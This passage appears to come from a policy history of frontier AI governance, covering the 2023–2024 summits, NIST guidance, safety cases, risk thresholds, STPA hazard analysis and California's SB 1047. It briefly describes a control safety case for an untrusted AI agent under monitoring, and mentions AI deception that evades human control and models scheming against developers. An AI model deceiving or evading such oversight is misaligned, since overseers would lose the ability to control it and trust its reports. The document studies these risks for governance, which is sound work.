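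The document does not mention safety cases, ISO or IEC standards, or the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. It mentions NIST once, as the keeper of a database of software vulnerabilities. The closest it comes to a safety case is suggesting that, before training, developers give the authorities an overall assessment of why the training run is sufficiently low-risk. The government did not propose giving anyone the power to reject that assessment.

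Officials thanked ten contributors, mostly research institutes and think tanks, including the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and the Future of Life Institute. None was a standards organisation. Officials also showed the document to the companies before publishing it.

### What participants agreed at Bletchley

About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the main AI developers, the Frontier Model Forum and the Alignment Research Center. Half of the 40 industry organisations came from the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The government's list includes one body that sets technical standards, the UN's International Telecommunication Union, but not ISO, IEC, the engineers' association IEEE or the British Standards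 Institution. It names governments but not their delegates, so some delegations may have included people from national standards agencies such as NIST.

Standards and safety engineering still came up at the roundtables, according to the chairs' notes, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Donelan chaired a session on what developers should do "to scale capability responsibly", a question taken from the company policies. The session went further than those policies, concluding that they were "just the baseline" and that governments still needed to set standards and regulate. Another group, chaired by the British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, concluded that there was "a lot to learn from safety engineering" and that vendors should bear the burden of proving safety.

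The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records agreement on the need for common international standards that are scientifically measurable. It also records two ideas familiar from safety engineering: that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, perhaps once it met certain capability thresholds, and that governments could set limits on how often a machine may fail. The British government placed all of this among the "more ambitious policies" for later meetings. Governments and companies agreed on a plan for testing new models, but in *Safety Testing* (2023) shared standards were to follow "in due course". Participants meanwhile welcomed the British list of processes and "the detailed precedent it established".

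The Bletchley summit's main text was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". They mentioned codes of conduct but not technical standards, and recognised that national approaches might differ. The declaration created no legal duties for states or companies.

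### The code that the G7 negotiated in the same months

The G7 countries had begun talks in May 2023 at their summit in Hiroshima. As the National Law Review reported, their leaders announced a code of conduct on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. Britain, the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Canada took part in both the G7 talks and the Bletchley summit.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is also voluntary, but it covers "advanced AI systems" rather than frontier AI, and organisations should follow it "in line with a risk-based approach". The first of the code's accompanying principles covers measures before and during a system's "placement on the market", a phrase also used in EU product law. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a reference page from a US policy group, lists the code's eleven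 actions. The table roughly matches them to the British processes.

| British process | Nearest action in the Hiroshima code |
|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | AI governance and risk management |
| Model evaluations and red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | Risk identification |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Public reporting; information sharing |
| Security controls | Security controls |
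| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Vulnerability monitoring after deployment |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Content provenance |
| Research on AI risks | Safety research |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | No separate action; partly under monitoring after deployment |
| Data input controls and audits | Data input safeguards |
| None | Technical standards |
| None | AI for global challenges |

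The two lists overlap because they share a source. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised the code for building on the White House commitments of July 2023. Even when governments negotiated among themselves, they started partly from what companies had already promised.

The G7 code and company policies differ over scaling and standards. The code includes an action on technical standards, but none of its eleven headings concerns thresholds. It also has political content that company policies lack. AGORA (2023), an online archive of AI policy documents, describes it as prohibiting harmful applications that undermine democratic values or human rights. G7 leaders could agree on that wording more easily than the wider group at Bletchley, which included China and Saudi Arabia.

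Deadlines alone did not force governments to adopt capability thresholds, since the G7 also had a deadline and did not use them. But a company could follow the G7's Hiroshima code without deciding in advance which test result would make it stop.

### The Seoul commitments

In *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers told Parliament on 9 November that South Korea would co-host a smaller summit within six months and that France would hold the next full one in a year. Each meeting gave participants a deadline for showing progress.

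On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

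*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) requires each signatory to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the summit in France. Few signatories already had anything similar. The framework must set thresholds for severe risk, explain how the company chose them, and give examples of situations it would consider intolerable. It must describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds and the steps the company will take if a model exceeds them. If no safeguard can keep a risk below its threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model. The company must also assign staff and resources to the work and tell the public how it is carrying out its commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

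Much of the wording of the Seoul commitments could come from a standards document. Companies agree to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", consider the context of deployment and "foreseeable use and misuse", and proceed only if "residual risks" stay below the thresholds. They also promise to contribute to international standards and take them into account. The commitments do not use the phrases "capability threshold" or "responsible scaling".

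A closing note allows companies to set thresholds using "model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk ...". The only condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. A company worried that its model might help a novice make a pathogen could define its threshold as a limit on how much the model helps or as a maximum yearly probability of a deadly release. It could also treat publishing the model's weights as intolerable while allowing access through its own service.

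The commitments are less clear about who decides. They place a threshold where risks "would be deemed intolerable" but do not specify by whom. The law firm Freshfields wrote in its summary that the company itself would decide. Trusted outsiders, including the company's home government, give input "as appropriate". The signatories did not agree on a common, precise definition, as Tech Monitor reported, so two companies could set very different limits and both keep their promises. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why. The commitments are voluntary, set no penalty for breaking them, and appoint no one to check compliance.

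### From many kinds of threshold to one

The published frameworks used little of the freedom that the Seoul wording allowed. When METR compared them in August 2024, it described them as organised around capability thresholds. This is most likely because the first companies already had such policies and did not need to rewrite them. The Seoul wording was broad enough to cover those policies, which may be why the companies could sign it.

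The companies also had a practical argument against risk thresholds, which state both likelihood and harm. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's trade group, accepted in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that these thresholds are the most directly linked to effects on society. But it called them "currently challenging to implement" because frontier models have so many uses that reliable estimates are hard to produce.

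The Forum represents companies that prefer their own thresholds, but independent researchers made much the same point. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an example of the alternative, a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a set amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. The paper calls such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to use.

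Risk estimates are also easy to skew. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a risk threshold. A capability test leaves less room for this, though the company still chooses the test and decides what counts as passing. Like the Seoul note, the survey recommends basing different thresholds on different measures, including capabilities, computing power and the probability of harm.

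The companies did not gain much precision by choosing capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic defined its risk indicators only in words. Anthropic required its stricter deployment safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse but gave no numerical threshold or measurable criterion. A company could have drafted a Seoul risk threshold just as loosely.

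Governments narrowed the idea too. In a ministerial statement at the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations undertook to develop shared risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* explained that this included agreeing when "model capabilities could pose 'severe risks'" without safeguards. The nations used the word "risk", as the British had in their list of processes, but described it through capabilities. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the statement also called for risk management frameworks that work across borders, which is closer to what ISO does.

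### Whether the summits fixed the vocabulary

Summits tend to adopt existing texts because the host announces a date before anyone has drafted the agreement. Officials then look for material that the expected signatories can accept quickly, and the safest choice is something that some of them have already promised. Six of the nine processes on the British list were chosen this way. Signatories that have not yet made such promises then face a deadline, and the easiest way to meet it is to adapt a competitor's published policy. The Seoul signatories had less than a year, whereas NIST had taken 18 months over its general framework.

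This account is an inference from the dates, since the British papers do not cite the timetable as a reason for their wording. Scaling policies were also spreading without help from a summit. METR was promoting them, and OpenAI published its own in December 2023, months before the Seoul commitments.

The summits contributed the form of the commitments. By the end of the Seoul summit, firms from six countries had promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds, safeguards and a commitment to stop, and governments had put the term "frontier AI" into an international declaration. The Seoul text left open what to measure, and the choice of capabilities came mainly from the companies.

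Standards bodies might have changed the result if they had been more involved, but they had little to offer on the most advanced models. ISO and IEC did not publish even their general management standard until a month after Bletchley. The lack of a suitable text is only part of the explanation, though. NIST's framework, published nine months before the summit, advised organisations to cease development where catastrophic risks are present. The British officials could have cited that passage beside their own advice on pausing, but they did not.

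Specialists from older industries joined the discussion later. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that representatives of nuclear power and aviation discussed thresholds with Google DeepMind, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum at the summit in France in early 2025. The companies' frameworks were due by that summit.

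## What standards bodies and safety engineers proposed for frontier AI, 2023–2025

Governments asked standards bodies for guidance on frontier models, and the largest request came from the United States. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on generative AI and on testing the most capable models. Over the next two years, researchers also tried to adapt the methods of nuclear and aviation safety to AI. Legislators drafting bills in 2024 and 2025 therefore had alternatives to the developers' terms, but most were late or unfinished, and the strictest had requirements that nobody could yet meet.

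### The White House order and its tasks for NIST

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its text in the Federal Register, defines these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, can be used in many contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Models that could easily be modified to perform well at such tasks also count. The definition gives three examples of these tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

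Officials defined the models by what they can do, six weeks after Anthropic's first policy took effect. A model meets their definition even if its developer has added safeguards that keep users from accessing its dangerous abilities. Anthropic had similarly disregarded trained refusals when it assessed a model.

In practice, the order used a computing threshold in place of this definition. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers. Until the department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in July. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the figure was 10^23. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST had written guidance on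 testing, they had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. The reporting duty attached no consequences to test results, so a company could have reported that a model did alarmingly well on one of these tests and then released it.

Biden also planned to turn NIST's general framework into binding rules, though for owners of critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to work the AI RMF into safety guidelines for them. White House officials then had another 240 days to coordinate agencies in making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. If both stages had taken all their allotted time, the second would have ended in late December 2024. The rules would have covered organisations that use AI to run essential services, so even on schedule they would have given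 frontier developers little to comply with.

President Trump rescinded President Biden's order on 20 January 2025. A later order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, directed officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new administration's policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them where appropriate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an order of June 2026 contains some similar tasks and expands voluntary national security oversight without requiring licences. That order covers "covered frontier models", so by then the White House was also using the developers' word "frontier".

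### How far NIST adopted the language of capabilities

NIST finished its first documents on 26 July 2024, the last of the 270 days. They included the final version of its Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI RMF, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The AI RMF leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, so a legislator who cited the profile would still have had to find an acceptable level of risk elsewhere.

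The same day, NIST published the first draft of AI 800-1, which is closer to the company policies and deals with the deliberate misuse of dual-use foundation models. Staff at the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, wrote it. They released a second draft on 15 January 2025, with comments open until 15 March. Biden's order ended five days after the second draft appeared.

The second draft of NIST's voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommends that developers start before training by forecasting a model's abilities, based on the record of similar models already in use. For each way someone might misuse these abilities, the developer writes a threat profile naming the likely attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. The developer then estimates how likely and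 how serious the harm is, compared with what the attacker could do with other tools.

The developer then plans safeguards for each capability it expects the model to have. Before deployment, it tests the model, starting with automated tests that need few resources and moving to more intensive ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. It also has red teams try to get past the safeguards. NIST wants these teams to know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would, and suggests making their task easier if they have less time or expertise than an attacker would. If a model is safe only as long as nobody steals it, NIST advises developing it only once the risk of theft is under control, and adjusting or halting development if that risk rises.

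Much of this matches company practice. NIST advises developers to plan safeguards by capability and measure capabilities in stages, and it accepts that they may have to stop. But the planning practice does not name a capability level at which particular safeguards are needed. Each developer chooses its own criteria, based on its own risk tolerance, and documents why its safeguards are adequate.

Unlike a capability threshold, NIST's draft also accounts for the likelihood of misuse, because misuse depends on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences as well as on the model. NIST had therefore adopted the companies' capability tests as part of a conventional risk assessment, with no common threshold.

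NIST acknowledged that the methods were immature. A model may do well on a cheap test and fail under realistic conditions. Testers cannot safely or ethically imitate some attacks. Few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate in the real world. In its comments on the first draft, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where it could offer no technical guidance. The group's members had an interest in lighter expectations, but the point matters for legislation because a court would struggle to justify fining a company for not following a practice that has no technical guidance.

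### Safety cases for models

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed affirmative safety, which would have the developer argue that its model was safe enough. That March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described in *Safety Cases* how developers might do so. They could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that their controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one. For much more powerful systems, they might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

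These arguments suit different stages of development. While a model is weak, the developer only needs to show inability, using evidence from dangerous-capability evaluations. This is close to showing that the model remains below a capability threshold. Once the model passes that threshold, the inability argument fails and the developer needs another, for which evidence is harder to find.

The UK AI Safety Institute, which the British government launched around the time of the Bletchley summit, helped develop examples of the first two. In November 2024 Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, several of them from the institute, published a template for arguing that a model's abilities do not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides that claim by the routes through which a model could contribute to an attack. For each route it chooses proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the work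 an attacker would need help with, then sets the test conditions and reports the result. A critic can challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out a missing route or showing that the model would have succeeded with better prompting.

Korbak, Clymer and colleagues sketched the second kind in January 2025. They imagined an AI agent that does research inside a company that does not trust it. The company cannot argue that the agent is harmless, so it argues that the company's monitoring would catch or stop harmful behaviour. Its evidence comes from exercises in which one team attacks the controls and another maintains them.

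Both examples remained proposals, and the more demanding safety arguments had less support. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (February 2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a method of giving strong assurance about large language models. They expected capability tests to become insufficient once models could cause serious harm, because developers would then need positive evidence that the models would not cause it. A law that required a full safety case for such a model in 2025 might have amounted to a ban, which some people would have welcomed but which a legislature would have had to intend.

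### Putting numbers on the risk

A safety case also needs somebody to decide what "acceptable" means. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Ziosi and colleagues trace to the US Federal Aviation Administration. That limit depends on a definition of catastrophic failure (conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing), a unit of exposure (the flight hour), and an agency that can refuse to certify an aircraft.

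Manufacturers must also show that they meet the limit, which they do largely by calculation. Suppose an aircraft would be lost only if two systems failed in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is about one in ten billion per hour, a tenth of the limit.

This is hard to repeat for a language model, which has no obvious unit of exposure like the flight hour. Multiplying failure probabilities also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An attacker's wording that gets past a model's refusal training may also get past the filter that screens conversations, in which case the two safeguards give little more protection than one.

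Campos and colleagues proposed a framework that starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer must not exceed. They prefer to state it as a probability and a severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, they accept a probability for a described scenario, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

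The developer then translates the tolerance into two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators are signs of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. Key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work, such as how often users get around them. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold, so a model that reaches the first must have safeguards that meet the second. If the developer cannot reach the required level of control, it must pause development.

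Any two of the tolerance, the danger and the controls determine the third. In a simplified example with invented figures, 20 groups a year attempt a certain attack with a model's help, and each has a 0.5% chance of success. That makes 0.1 expected successes a year, or one per decade. If the tolerance is one success per century, the safeguards have to stop at least 90% of the attempts. If a better model doubles each group's chance of success, they have to stop at least 95%.

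Capability thresholds remain in this scheme, and Campos and colleagues call them the most important risk indicators. The difference is that a developer has to explain why it set a threshold at a particular level. That explanation can be wrong if its inputs are wrong. If 200 groups would attempt the attack, the safeguards have to stop 99% of attempts, and a company that planned for 20 groups would far exceed its risk tolerance without knowing it.

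To obtain such inputs, Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys in which experts might, for example, identify the hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then form a benchmark whose scores indicate real-world risk. In the framework's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, would require a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that linking benchmark scores to risk remains challenging and would need better methods.

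Campos and colleagues also thought that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do. They wrote that no AI developer had set its own tolerance in this form. A developer that chooses its safeguards without stating a tolerance still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders cannot tell how much. Until regulators acted, Campos and colleagues wanted developers to state their tolerance openly, consult the public about it, and justify large departures from what other industries accept.

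### A hazard analysis of an AI system

Calculations like these cover only the routes to harm that somebody has thought of. To find more of them, Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tested Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering technique used in aviation, rail and the car industry. Many older techniques focus on finding components that could break. STPA is based on the idea that accidents happen when a system fails to control itself properly, which can occur even when every component works as designed.

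The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses that the people involved refuse to accept, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses under the worst conditions.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back. The controllers can be people, teams, computer programs or AI models.
3. They examine each instruction and consider how it could become unsafe. It might be missing, wrong, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
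4. They work out why each unsafe instruction might occur, and use the answers to design safeguards.

Suspending a user's account illustrates the third step. The company might fail to suspend someone who is misusing the model, suspend the wrong person, suspend a user only after they have what they wanted, or lift the suspension too soon. Testing the model would not reveal any of these problems, because they lie in the company's procedures.

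Mylius applied the method to the safety case that Korbak and colleagues sketched for an untrusted agent working inside a company. He traced one of 18 hazards to possible technical, human, operational and organisational causes, and concluded that addressing these causes would have strengthened the safety case. The published company frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways to find hazards, but by his account none describes a systematic method.

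This is modest evidence. Mylius claims only that unstructured methods may miss the causes he found, and accepts that other systematic methods might have found them too. Korbak and colleagues had not tried to be exhaustive, nobody analysed the same system without STPA for comparison, and the system existed only on paper. Mylius lists causes without probabilities, arguing that there is too little data on frontier AI to calculate them.

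STPA may take less work than developers fear. In a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found a number of defects. Google estimates that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius proposes a similar pilot at AI companies, with one or two people and a few weeks of training. But Google's services are ordinary software, so its pilot does not show how well STPA would work on an AI model whose behaviour even the developer cannot fully predict.

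The results of such an analysis can structure a safety case, in which the developer claims to have prevented each hazard and must give evidence of a safeguard against each cause. Mylius also cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's prediction that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, because they would struggle with both security and models that scheme against their developers.

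### Company frameworks against ISO standards

In an October 2025 study led from the University of Oxford, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, following the order of an ISO risk assessment. The co-authors included Campos and people from the Standards Council of Canada and other standards organisations, so the comparison comes partly from people who favour standards. They judged published documents, and a company may do more internally than it publishes.

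| Step | What the standards expect | What the five frameworks contain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | Criteria based on likelihood and consequences | Thresholds for separate dangers, mostly in words, with few reasons given and little about likelihood or severity |
| Risk identification | A broad search that covers sources, events, impacts and the limits of knowledge | Mainly a list of catastrophic risks chosen in advance; Meta also describes expert workshops and threat scenarios |
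| Risk analysis | Several techniques, leading to an estimate of likelihood and severity | Mainly model evaluations, with little on how a test score translates into risk |
| Risk evaluation | Comparison with the criteria before and after safeguards | Comparison of capabilities with thresholds; Microsoft assesses risk both before and after safeguards |
| Risk treatment | Reasons for each measure, a plan for it, and a check on what risk remains | Lists of possible safeguards; OpenAI also explains how it selects them and judges whether they suffice |

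The thresholds are hard to compare, even within one company, because they don't specify likelihood or severity. OpenAI uses the same labels, "high" and "critical", for different dangers, but outsiders cannot tell whether "high" for cyberattacks means the same level of risk as "high" for biological weapons. A numerical criterion such as deaths per year would apply to both.

The preset lists are deliberate. OpenAI, for example, includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. This keeps the work manageable but excludes severe dangers that are hard to measure. Standards for risk assessment avoid this problem because they prescribe a method for finding risks, though researchers have hardly tried it on frontier AI.

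Meta assesses residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, before it decides on deployment, and Microsoft considers whether a model's benefits outweigh that risk. But most of the companies' frameworks lack a published procedure for deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. Guide 51, the joint ISO and IEC guide to writing safety into standards, makes reassessing risk after safeguards a regular step, which separates the choice of safeguards from the decision to release.

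The companies were ahead of the standards in other respects. Some of their frameworks provide for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, its AI version and Guide 51 do not explicitly cover. Several involve outsiders in testing, which the standards rarely mention. Anthropic and Microsoft first run a quick assessment and do a deeper one only if the first gives a warning sign. Guide 51 has a detailed section on risk analysis but does not include this two-stage approach. The frameworks also contain safeguards specific to AI, such as filters against misuse and release in stages. A bill that only required developers to follow ISO's risk standards would have left out all of these.

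A drafter would also have had to choose between ISO's definitions of risk management. In their 2026 review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues follow the structure of ISO 31000 but take their priorities from Guide 51, which deals with harm to people. They avoid ISO 31000's term "risk treatment" because it includes transferring or accepting a risk, and neither reduces harm. Insurance is the usual way to transfer a risk, so a law that required "treatment" of the risk that a model helps somebody make a pathogen could, read literally, have let a developer comply by buying insurance.

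The 2026 review sorts the remaining problems into three kinds: those where scientists do not yet agree, those where company practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies have not done it properly. Although the review deliberately offers no solutions, its categories are useful to legislators, who cannot create scientific agreement by law but can require companies to follow accepted practice.

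### What a legislator could have used

California's legislature considered its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act followed in 2025. The table lists what standards bodies and safety engineers had proposed by then and what a drafter would still have needed to make each proposal an enforceable duty.

| Proposal | Date | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | A consequence when a model tests as dangerous |
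| Safety cases and affirmative safety | 2024 to early 2025 | An agreed level of acceptable risk, and a regulator able to judge the argument |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | An acceptable level of risk |
| NIST's AI 800-1 | Drafts in July 2024 and January 2025 | A final text, and a point at which safeguards become compulsory |
| *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | February 2025 | A tolerance set by a public authority, and data on likelihood |
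| Mylius's STPA study | September 2025 | A trial on a real system, and a rule for which hazards are acceptable |
| The Oxford comparison by Ziosi and colleagues | October 2025 | A standard that puts its recommendations into practice |

A legislature could have set the acceptable level of risk itself. Choosing how many expected deaths to tolerate is a political decision, and regulators of aircraft and reactors have already made similar ones. Legislators might have been uncomfortable writing such a number into a statute, but they could have done so without waiting for scientists.

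The lack of data on likelihood was a greater obstacle, as the calculation with 20 and 200 groups shows. AI 800-1 begins to address this by recommending that developers compare their past predictions with what happened after similar models came into use. That record would take years to build. A law could have started it by requiring companies to publish estimates before imposing any limit on them, though there would have been no limit in the meantime.

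A safety case depends on a regulator who can find weaknesses in its technical argument. NIST noted that knowledge about chemical and biological weapons is so scarce and closely guarded that developers may lack it. A state government would have had to compete with the companies it oversaw to recruit people who understood both machine learning and weapons, and it might not have had access to classified information. NIST could not take on this role because it had no power to reject a company's safety case.

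Capability thresholds also require someone to set the level, produce the data and check the result, but these requirements are easier to meet. The company can set the level and produce the data itself, and an inspector can do much of the checking by reading the company's records.

As a middle course, a bill could have required each developer to state how much risk it accepts, explain its thresholds in terms of likelihood and severity, describe how it searches for hazards, and assess what risk remains after safeguards. A legislature could have required this without an official number, accident statistics or a staff of weapons experts. Campos and colleagues, Mylius, and Ziosi and colleagues all recommended parts of this for developers in 2025, and most of it had already appeared in ISO 31000 and in objections Campos raised in October 2023. Developers could have answered vaguely, but published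 answers would have let outsiders compare companies' risk tolerances.

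## California's SB 1047 and its veto, 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have been the first American law to make developers of the largest AI models test them for safety. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 in May. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. The Assembly passed the last version by about three to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

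### How the bill's terms changed

Each of the bill's main terms can be followed through its amendments. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the March version in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the June version, with changes marked, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The final text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The committees gave a source only for the computing threshold, so the other origins in the table are inferred by comparing the texts.

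| Term | Meaning and changes | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations; by June, only if the computing power also cost over $100 million | The computing figure is from Executive Order 14110; the cost test is the drafters' own |
| Hazardous capability | An ability to enable mass casualties or similar harm that would be much harder to cause without the model; gone after June | The developers' idea of dangerous capabilities, under a new name |
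| Critical harm | Mass casualties from certain weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from an AI model's own crimes, or comparable harm; the central term from June | The drafters, with dangers similar to those in the executive order |
| Safety and security protocol | A written plan for tests, safeguards and shutdown; in every version | Company scaling policies, under a new name |
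| Reasonable assurance | Confidence short of "full certainty or practical certainty"; gone by the final text | The drafters, though auditors also use the phrase |
| Reasonable care | The care that a court would expect of a sensible developer; in the final text | Tort law, which deals with liability for injuries |
| Full shutdown | Stopping a model's training and operation; later only for models and copies that the developer controls | The drafters; companies had promised pauses |

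The word "frontier" is in the bill's title and in the name of the board it would have created, but the bill does not define it.

The March version of the bill worked much like a scaling policy. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability after leaving a margin for safety and accounting for later modifications by outside experts. A developer that could make this determination was exempt from most of the bill's duties. Otherwise, it had to put safeguards in place and test the model again after training.

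The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model before training it. The Senate committee replied that developers only had to decide whether they could rule the danger out, and that most of them probably could not. Anthropic's policy avoided the problem by testing at intervals during training. The drafters renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", according to a marked-up text on LegiPlex. In June the Assembly committee removed the exemption, reasoning that the whole bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky.

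The committee removed "hazardous capability" at the same time. The bill had defined critical harm by referring to hazardous capability, whose definition was little more than a list of harms, so one term was enough. The old definition also counted only harms that would be much harder to cause without the model. The committee pointed out that this might exclude a robot's stabbing spree, since its maker could have stabbed people without it. The final text instead excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It did not treat other covered models as alternative sources, much as Anthropic had left competitors' models out of its baseline.

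These changes moved the bill further from developers' terms. A developer now had to judge whether its model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which depends on likelihood and safeguards as well as on what the model can do. The June version still required a developer's protocol to name the test results that would give reasonable assurance. The final version required only a testing procedure, so it contained no capability threshold.

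The harms in the bill were also much smaller than those in company policies. Anthropic's first policy dealt with damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, hundreds of times the bill's $500 million. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but thought $500 million remarkably high and very hard to assess in early tests.

The bill's reasonable care standard also tied it to company policies. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. It would also have considered whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models. None of these factors would have been conclusive, but a company with a weak policy would have looked careless if most others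 had adopted strict thresholds and normal if most others' policies were also weak.

### NIST's guidance in the bill

In February, Wiener presented the bill as a way to make NIST's work binding. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, came out on the day NIST launched a consortium to support its AI Safety Institute. Wiener promised to carry the consortium's work forward and "codify those best practices in statute", although the consortium did not have any best practices yet.

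The March version went a long way towards keeping that promise. It required developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included applicable guidance from NIST and from a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Covered guidance also included safety standards from standards-setting organisations and industry best practices, such as the tests that developers of comparable models used. A company that ignored applicable NIST guidance could therefore have broken state law.

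Trade associations objected that developers could not know which practices or organisations would count, and wanted the state to wait until the US AI Safety Institute had finished its work. Wiener answered that he had left the definition open on purpose, because nobody could yet specify all the appropriate guidelines or who would write them.

In June the Assembly committee replaced the duty to implement covered guidance with a duty to consider guidance from NIST, the Frontier Model Division and reputable standard-setting organisations. The final text added the US AI Safety Institute and industry best practices. It refers to standards and best practices in these places:

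| Who | What the final bill required |
|---|---|
| Developers | Consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, NIST, the state's Government Operations Agency and other reputable standard-setting organisations |
| Developers, once a year | Review the protocol in light of the model's changed capabilities and industry best practices |
| Operators of large computing clusters | Consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, NIST and other reputable standard-setting organisations |
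| Auditors | Follow best practices for auditors |
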